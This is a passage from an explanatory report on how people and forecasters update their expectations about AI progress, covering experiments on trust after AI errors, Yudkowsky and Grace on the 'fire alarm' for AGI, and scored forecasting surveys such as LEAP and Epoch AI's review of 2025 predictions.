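Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is a person's belief that it will be right, and α sets how much wrong answers count. With α = 1, the score suits someone who uses a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong. With α = 99, it suits someone who insists on 99% confidence, as a doctor might. The researchers rescaled the scores so that perfect beliefs score 1.

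GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569, against 0.466 for Alpaca, a small model) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379, against Alpaca's 0.392). People were too confident about the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Strong models can fail where people don't expect it. For example, Llama-2, another of the eight, correctly tracked which positions football team members were playing, then failed on an almost identically worded problem.

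The reversal at the 99% threshold is small and comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The calculation also used the program's predictions of what people would think, rather than answers from people who had used each model. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's clear lead disappeared once errors mattered more. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but a rare mistake can still do serious harm if nobody expects it.

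### Hard for people, hard for machines

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people expect the same tasks to be difficult for AI as for humans. This assumption, which they call "human projection", could produce many of these errors. Someone who holds it will treat success on a hard task as strong evidence of general ability, and failure on an easy task as strong evidence of incompetence. Similar reasoning usually works when teachers judge students, because a student who can do calculus can nearly always add.

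To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks for which the assumption was false. They gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it was no better at problems that nearly everyone could solve than at those most people got wrong.

The researchers then paid 911 people small bonuses for predicting ChatGPT's answers accurately. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Their expectation fell by about three percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of humans who got a problem wrong. Among another 222 people, who predicted the answers of a randomly chosen human, it fell by between six and seven points. The difficulty of a problem for humans therefore affected people's predictions about ChatGPT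 about half as much as their predictions about other humans.

In the next part of the experiment, participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on a hard problem, saw its answer to a different problem, and then revised their prediction. A success raised their expectations by an estimated 13 or so percentage points more if the problem they saw was hard for humans than if it was easy. A failure lowered expectations more if the problem was easy, but by only about five points. How hard a problem was for humans made no difference to ChatGPT's performance, so a success on a hard problem should have counted no more than a success on an easy one.

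In the famous demonstrations of 2026, AI succeeded at tasks that are extremely hard for humans. Someone who projects human difficulty onto AI would conclude from the Riemann proof that the same model could easily plan a wedding. The experiment does not show that this conclusion is false, because Dreyfuss and Raux chose a case in which human difficulty did not predict AI performance. Where the two are related, projection would make people's predictions more accurate.

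A further experiment tested whether people correct the error after seeing many results. Each of 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the problems marked blue and 23% of those marked green, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to use the AI for green problems only.

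For half the participants, the researchers gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them. At the end, 34% of this group chose the AI for every problem, and 55% chose the best policy. Of the other half, who saw the AI described as a "black box", 15% chose it for every problem and 73% chose the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction fits the theory that people who see an AI beat humans at hard problems will expect it to win at easy ones too if they think of it as a kind of person.

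Dreyfuss and Raux also modelled the effects of projection as a technology improves. In their model, people who reason this way update too little at first and adopt AI later than they should. They then update too much and use it even for tasks that humans still do better.

The pair also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions from parents. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but the experiment showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of its useless ones. Half saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and half saw stranger ones. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, recommending baby food is a stranger mistake than explaining where to install the seat. Trust fell 75% further among those who saw the strange mistakes, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Later,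 1.3% of them used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the others, but these figures represent only about six and fifteen people.

### A failure to find the same effect

Other researchers expected the same pattern but did not find it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded.

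More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but this difference could easily be chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of about three cents, roughly the effect of two extra errors. On a questionnaire, participants expected AI to be less useful after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones.

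Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if they can see the pattern clearly. Their participants watched ten attempts, arranged in order of difficulty, and could learn where the tool failed. In the part of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment that measured how people revised their predictions, each participant saw only one result and had to infer the rest from general assumptions. A reader who hears about one famous proof similarly has little else to go on.

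Ratings of safety software partly support the idea of projection. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes three experiments in which people rated an AI that had to spot anyone near a railway track. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see. Finding fifteen people earned the AI no higher rating than finding one, perhaps because people take success for granted when safety is at stake. The participants were judging performance they had just seen rather than predicting how the AI would do on its next task.

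### Which beliefs carry over to a new task

Vafa and colleagues found that people often learn nothing about one question from the answer to another. Seemingly in contrast, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Dreyfuss and Raux offer a way to reconcile such findings. People may believe in a general ability but think that some pairs of skills, such as mathematics and physics, depend on it in more similar ways than others, such as mathematics and literature.

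In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much people's beliefs about an AI carry over from one kind of task to another. Their 240 participants used the AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with 30 trials each. The researchers wrote the AI's outputs in advance so that they could set its accuracy on each task. Each time the task changed, they compared participants' expectations of the AI with their beliefs about it at the end of the previous task.

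Participants carried over part of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every ten percentage points more accurate they thought it was at the end of one task, they began the next expecting it to be three to four points more accurate. Someone who finished the grammar task thinking the AI was right 80% of the time, rather than 60%, would expect it to be six to eight points more accurate at travel planning.

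Starting afresh with each task, which the researchers treat as the rational benchmark, is too strict a standard. The system appeared to be the same across tasks, and good grammar may be some evidence of good planning. How much people should carry over from one task to the next depends on how strongly the system's abilities are related. The estimate may also include some general optimism, because people more inclined to trust automation began with higher expectations.

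Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but typically only about half as far as Bayes' theorem requires. This is some of the most direct evidence that people under-react to what they see an AI do, although repeated small laboratory tasks are very different from a single spectacular result.

People do not always under-react. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans judged from photographs whether people were over 21, then saw an AI's opinion and could revise their answers. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) Across 60,252 judgements, participants hardly revised their answers when the AI confirmed a confident belief, and revised them most when it contradicted one.

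Kovach and colleagues' participants moved further from confident beliefs than from uncertain ones. The usual Bayesian calculation gives a different result for advice of fixed reliability. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a belief from 50% to 75%, but raises a belief of 5% to only about 14%. A confident sceptic might react to a surprising AI result as the participants did, but people probably find it easier to change their minds about a stranger's age than about a view of AI they have defended in public.

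### Telling people that AI will arrive soon

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts about AI change what people expect for jobs and what they want from government. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. One group received no forecast. The others read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060.

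UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that people who read forecasts with earlier dates were generally no more worried about job losses than people who read forecasts with later dates. They were also no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment compared with reading none, but did not change the policies people wanted.

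UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the forecasts also did not change people's estimates of when the job losses would happen. Because even a forecast of 2026 did not bring those estimates forward, the policy result does not show whether people who really expected early job losses would want more retraining. Many participants may not have believed that AI would transform work within two years.

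Participants also read a prediction rather than seeing a machine do something new. People may dismiss a written forecast more easily than a demonstration, as French aviators dismissed reports of the Wrights' flights until they saw Wilbur fly. Even so, the experiment shows that publicising shorter AGI timelines may do little by itself to change what people want from government.

### The smoke-filled room

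Someone deciding how to react to an AI result also sees how other people are reacting. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how other people's reactions affect someone in possible danger. Students filled in questionnaires in a waiting room while the researchers released white smoke through a wall vent. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror for up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

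Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups (38%). If each had acted independently and been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In another version, each student sat with actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of ten students reported it, according to Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

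Part of the difference was that groups were slower to notice the smoke. Students who were alone noticed it in about five seconds, while more than twenty seconds passed before anyone in a group did, according to an open textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. But the smoke eventually filled the room, so the delay cannot explain why most groups never reported it.

The students may have seen that the others were calm and sincerely concluded that there was no danger, or they may have suspected a fire but not wanted to look frightened. Latané and Darley leaned towards the first explanation. The distinction matters for AI because a private survey could detect fear that people hide, but not fear that the calm of others has already removed.

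### Waiting for an alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky used the smoke-filled room experiment to argue that there will never be a fire alarm for AGI. Fire alarms are usually false, so they are weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He argued that people still leave when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else can hear it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no AI result short of AGI itself to make concern socially safe in this way.

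One reason is that people can always dispute what a result means. The impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be easier than people had thought, as many concluded about chess after Deep Blue. Critics who say this about a newly mastered task will often be right, and they will sound just as reasonable when they are eventually wrong.

Yudkowsky did not expect experts to give early warning of AGI. Leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI impressed them as truly intelligent. Yudkowsky thought these signs would come only when AGI was about to arrive or already had. At one conference, a panel agreed that AGI was far away, and Yudkowsky asked its members to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two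 of them suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80 to 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns. The best systems then scored 50 to 60% on that test, and within months one had reached about 70%. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about the coming decades did not come from any detailed view of what AI would do next.

Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for an unmistakable sign will wait too long and should act on the evidence they already have. In a reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts tentatively accepts that people are less cautious when they fear looking scared, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome that fear, or that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm also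 rang. Grace thinks real alarms help mostly in other ways, for instance because they wake people who are asleep or because someone in authority orders everyone out.

On this view, societies usually become concerned about a danger gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. One of Grace's examples is the ozone layer. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have led several countries to ban the chemicals that damage it, but scientists presumably wrote the report because some people were already worried. AI results can also help concern build without persuading everyone at once, because it is easier to point to something GPT-3 can do than to admit to a private feeling that AI is frightening.

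Yudkowsky and Grace mainly disagree about whether the years before AGI will bring useful new evidence. Yudkowsky expected people to remain just as uncertain until AGI arrives, in which case they would gain little by waiting. Grace expects the evidence and the debate to keep developing, which would let people respond gradually while correcting for a general bias towards calm.

The forum post *Pulling the Fire Alarm* fits Grace's account. Its writer declared a personal alarm more than three years after first considering it. Several events led to this, none of them decisive alone, including instructions at work to stop writing code by hand and an AI model solving the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. But Yudkowsky could reply that this was one person's threshold, and that an alarm works only if everyone else hears it too.

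The smoke-filled room experiment shows that people with the same evidence can react less in a group than alone, so public calm is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. It does not show that this effect lasts for years. The students had six minutes and little chance to investigate, whereas people who follow AI can read, argue, test the systems themselves and listen to dissenters. Some people also gain attention, money or votes by raising an alarm, which nobody in the waiting room could do. The 1964 killing of Kitty Genovese in New York, which prompted this research, is also a weaker example of apathy than the first newspaper reports suggested. According to the podcast Skeptoid, later reporting found that only a few people had seen or heard anything and that three did help, though too late. Some witnesses knew what was happening and did nothing.

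If people are hiding their concern about AI, they should express more of it in private surveys and anonymous forecasts than in public. Menon and Zhang's participants answered a survey rather than speaking in front of colleagues, and earlier dates still did not worry them more, so embarrassment is a poor explanation for that result. Latané and Darley's explanation fits better, because people who have taken years of calm around them as evidence may sincerely see little to fear. But people who have considered the forecasts carefully and found them unconvincing may also see little to fear, and the survey does not distinguish between the two groups.

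## How forecasts of AI progress have changed, and how they scored

Experiments show how people react to an AI result within minutes. To find out whether years of results have changed people's minds, researchers have asked the same questions again and compared the answers. They have also scored the forecasts whose dates have passed, though most of those scored so far covered only a few years.

### Before and after ChatGPT

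AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the last two surveys. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023 and that almost all the questions matched those in the earlier surveys.

The best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved only to 2060 in 2022, but to 2047 in 2023, which cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24 in little more than a year.

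The researchers also forecast when labour would be fully automated. Their date for a 50% chance moved from 2164 to 2116, according to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that language models drafted and researchers checked. RAND describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation, whether or not anyone used them. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. The 2023 forecasts for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, which suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

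The format of a question also affects the forecast. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, while others gave the chance of reaching it by a stated year. RAND estimates that such differences can move the forecast date by ten to fifteen years, even when the milestone is defined the same way.

Neither date is very reliable on its own. The shift between the surveys is better evidence, because the questions were nearly the same. But some of that shift may reflect who answered, since AI Impacts did not track the same people across surveys and invited authors from a wider range of publications in 2023.

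ChatGPT was probably not the only cause either, because OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Still, the shift suggests that AI researchers can revise their expectations quickly. ChatGPT also gave them a different kind of evidence from a first flight or a proof, because anyone could try it on their own work, in any subject, and see how far its abilities extended.

RAND's review finds that forecasts from prediction platforms and from models based on trends in computing power also shifted earlier, and concludes that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The agreement is probably weaker evidence than it appears, because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same AI releases.

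### A panel that answers the same question again

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The members of the public had actively participated in the institute's earlier research, and the researchers weight their answers to match the US population.

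Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and the researchers plan to repeat some questions every year. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, with prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In those surveys, they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

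The first question they repeated asks how important AI will be by 2040. It uses a scale from the writer Nate Silver that runs from 0 to 10 and, like the earthquake scale it imitates, is roughly logarithmic. LEAP offers only the levels from 5 upwards:

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
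| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

Respondents give each level a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. Each person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. It covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, as well as the public.

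| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than one. The superforecasters started lower than the experts and closed about half the gap.

The experts became more confident that AI would rank with electricity (level 8), but only slightly more confident that it would rank with the Industrial Revolution (level 9). The share of returning experts who thought level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. In the whole expert sample, the average probability given to level 9 or above rose from 32% to 35%.

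### Steadiness or inertia

The average rise is small but probably real. If individual changes followed a bell curve and 74% of them were smaller than one level, their standard deviation would be about 0.9. The average for 264 people would have a standard error of about 0.05, much less than the observed rise. The scale is logarithmic, so the rise is also larger than it looks. Technologies of the century are ten times rarer than technologies of the decade, and if each level also meant ten times the impact, a rise of 0.2 levels would mean about 1.6 times as much impact.

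Someone who already expected AI to improve during those nine months could reasonably have changed their forecast no more than this. The importance of AI in 2040 also depends on adoption and bottlenecks, and a better model may be little evidence about either. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, before that year's largest mathematical results.

But the panel's short-term forecasts suggest that its members did not fully expect the progress that followed. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One result can exaggerate the error, because the set had only 15 problems and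 33% meant solving five. A reader of the post pointed out that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one.

Something similar happened in spring 2026. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median forecast for the best result by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's forecast and nearly met the other two.

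The median expert also gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. METR had found that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a model would get from 3.1 hours to eight by early 2027. The 2030 forecast therefore implied a sharp slowdown, just after progress had beaten expectations. The superforecasters' median was 2028, closer to the trend, and the public's was 2037.

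These cases are evidence of inertia, but early results exaggerate it. A forecast that is too low is proven wrong as soon as a model exceeds it, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until its deadline. Scoring forecasts before their deadlines therefore overstates the share that were too low.

Asking the importance question several more times would provide a better test. Panellists who expect to raise their forecasts next year should raise them now, so the revisions of people who use evidence well should not follow a predictable pattern. A similar small rise every year would suggest that the panel absorbs only part of the evidence each time. Two sets of answers are too few to tell. The next two waves instead covered catastrophic risks, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and possible benefits, in June and July 2026.

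The survey wave on benefits helps explain why better AI might not change every forecast. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasts of global life satisfaction hardly differed between the two scenarios. Life satisfaction was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most groups expected it to be no higher than about 5.6 by 2040. Many panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had changed it much.

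### A vote share is not a probability

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Critics noticed that the panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, rather than the probability of each scenario.

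Suppose one panellist is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and 70% the moderate one. This panellist should answer 30% for the slow scenario, despite being sure that most of the panel will not choose it. Another panellist, who sees a 30% chance that everyone will choose the slow scenario and a 70% chance that nobody will, should also answer 30%. The institute accepted the point, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

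The critics also objected that the slow scenario was not very slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who expected much less progress still had to predict votes for the same three options. One of the report's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. A forecast of a scenario is hard to interpret if informed people disagree about whether it describes the present.

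LEAP's AGI question also depends on the panel's future opinion. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement and, if it happens, a median date of 2050.

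The institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Including that chance makes the overall probability by 2050 roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the probability conditional on it happening this century reaches 62.5%. Experts put that conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which implies a date in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions. It also describes opinion before November 2026, when several prominent forecasters became much more alarmed about the next few years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

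Another dispute is over how the institute summarized answers to a question about when AI will forecast better than people. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the summary gives a very different impression from the institute's full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter.

The importance question asks for probabilities directly, so it avoids the confusion over vote shares. But the institute considers it too subjective ever to score, so the answers can show whether people have changed their minds but not who was right.

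### Early forecasts that were too low

Forecasts about tests of AI are much easier to score. For a yes-or-no question, LEAP and many other projects use the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who gives 2% to an event that then happens scores 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1.

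Some of the worst early misses were in mathematics. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best model at the time scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022. That month Google's Minerva model scored 50%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to discuss threats to humanity and make forecasts, some about AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The table shows the chance each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

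| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result counts against the superforecasters. But the four misses are not independent evidence, because general improvement in language models drove all four results.

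Forecasters in the tournament overestimated progress in some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines need large investments in equipment before they can spread, whereas a developer can test a new language model on MATH within hours of training it.

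Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

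### The forecasts for 2025, scored

Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest invited people to predict AI progress over the year, and 421 did. The research group Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes, in a report written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
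|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
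| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it was easier than the starting figure of 2% suggests. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the record to 24%, and the organisers updated the figures on the survey page a few weeks after the survey opened. Forecasters who knew about o3 had to predict a rise of 16 percentage points rather than 38.

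Epoch AI calls the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate, which is fair for FrontierMath and RE-Bench. The direction was right for all five, but the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high and the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when it thought the outcome was 66.3%, but it later corrected that figure to 72.6%, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low.

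Some participants explained their reasoning. On Cybench, several did not extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, participants expected rapid progress partly because companies train their models to do well on that test, but they overestimated how much this training would help.

Outside the tests, revenue was nearly twice the forecast, while public concern rose much less than the median forecaster expected. The starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and Epoch AI estimates the true rate at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Even from that higher figure, forecasters who expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as many did, would have predicted at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Some of those with the highest forecasts for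 public concern thought that job losses or fears about safety would alarm people during the year.

The participants also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are. They gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% to the same rise in autonomy, and both happened. They gave only 30% to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which also happened. Forecasters underestimated how soon models would give meaningful help to people with basic training, which was enough to count as high risk under OpenAI's definition. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, which the definition also covered.

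Epoch AI suggests that people had less good data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. This fits the older studies of technology forecasts, which found that predictions about a technology were more accurate than predictions about its effects. Epoch AI also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people with short AGI timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The revenue figures are evidence against the claim about usefulness, since customers seem to have found the models useful sooner than even these forecasters predicted.

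Revenue of $30.4 billion is about 0.1% of annual US output, far too small to amount to general technological change. Knowing the true figure in advance would have given a forecaster good reason to expect faster adoption, but almost no reason to change a growth forecast for 2025.

### Who made the forecasts

Most of the 421 participants heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Among them, 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

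Such a group may be better informed about benchmarks than other people and more inclined to expect fast progress, so their accuracy does not show that AI researchers or economists would have done equally well. We also cannot tell whether the group was lucky, because there were only five benchmarks, all in the same year, and a trend in general capability would affect all of them.

Survey participants who expected AI to outperform everyone by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. The survey therefore gives little reason to treat accurate benchmark forecasts as evidence that AI will soon outperform everyone. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off if they believe the tests leave out most of what work requires.

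In the 2022 tournament, similarly, there was no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about the long-term risk of catastrophe. Among LEAP's public respondents, those with better forecasting records predicted slower progress in some applications of AI, such as drug discovery and driverless cars, but more investment in AI. These relationships were all weak. A good record of predicting scores a year ahead is therefore a reason to trust someone's next one-year forecast, but only slight evidence that their forecast for 2040 will be accurate.

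The organisers have since opened a new round, introduced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Once the results are in, researchers can check whether forecasters repeated their errors about revenue and public concern.

### What the public expects

Polls suggest that public opinion shifted noticeably when ChatGPT appeared and only a little afterwards. In Pew Research Center surveys, 37% of Americans in 2021 and 38% in 2022 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share rose to 52% in 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, although AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2025.

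The polling company Ipsos found a similar pattern in its international surveys. In late 2021, about 60% of respondents expected AI products to profoundly change their daily life within three to five years. The figure was 66% by mid-2023 and about the same in 2024. The share of workers who expected AI to change how they do their job within five years rose from 57% in 2023 to 60% in 2024.

Many people therefore expected large changes before most of the famous demonstrations, so their expectations had less room to rise. They may also learn more from a product they can use than from a result they read about. The timing fits both explanations, and the polls can't separate them.

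Americans are particularly pessimistic about jobs. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 64% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of the AI experts Pew surveyed. This helps explain why Menon and Zhang's warnings of job losses had so little effect, since many of their participants probably already expected losses.

The public is also less optimistic than specialists about AI's overall effects. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. When Pew asked a nationally representative sample a similar question in 2024, only 17% of adults gave a positive answer. LEAP's public panellists are experienced survey participants who agreed to make forecasts every month, so they may be more interested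 in AI, and more hopeful about it, than most people.

Among LEAP's public respondents, 48.6% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 66.7% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Experts were much more optimistic about problem-solving (72.7%) but about as pessimistic about relationships (68.4%).

Few of these expectations have become urgent political concerns. At the end of 2025, fewer than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, even though most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. People can believe that AI will change society over twenty years and still care more about this year's prices, and a poll question about only the most important problem would not record that belief.

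## Why economists expect large AI progress and near-normal growth

Karger and colleagues surveyed people about both AI and the economy, and found that economists expected substantial AI progress but growth of only 2.5% a year. Most polls ask about one or the other, but not how expectations of one depend on expectations of the other. From October 2025 to February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

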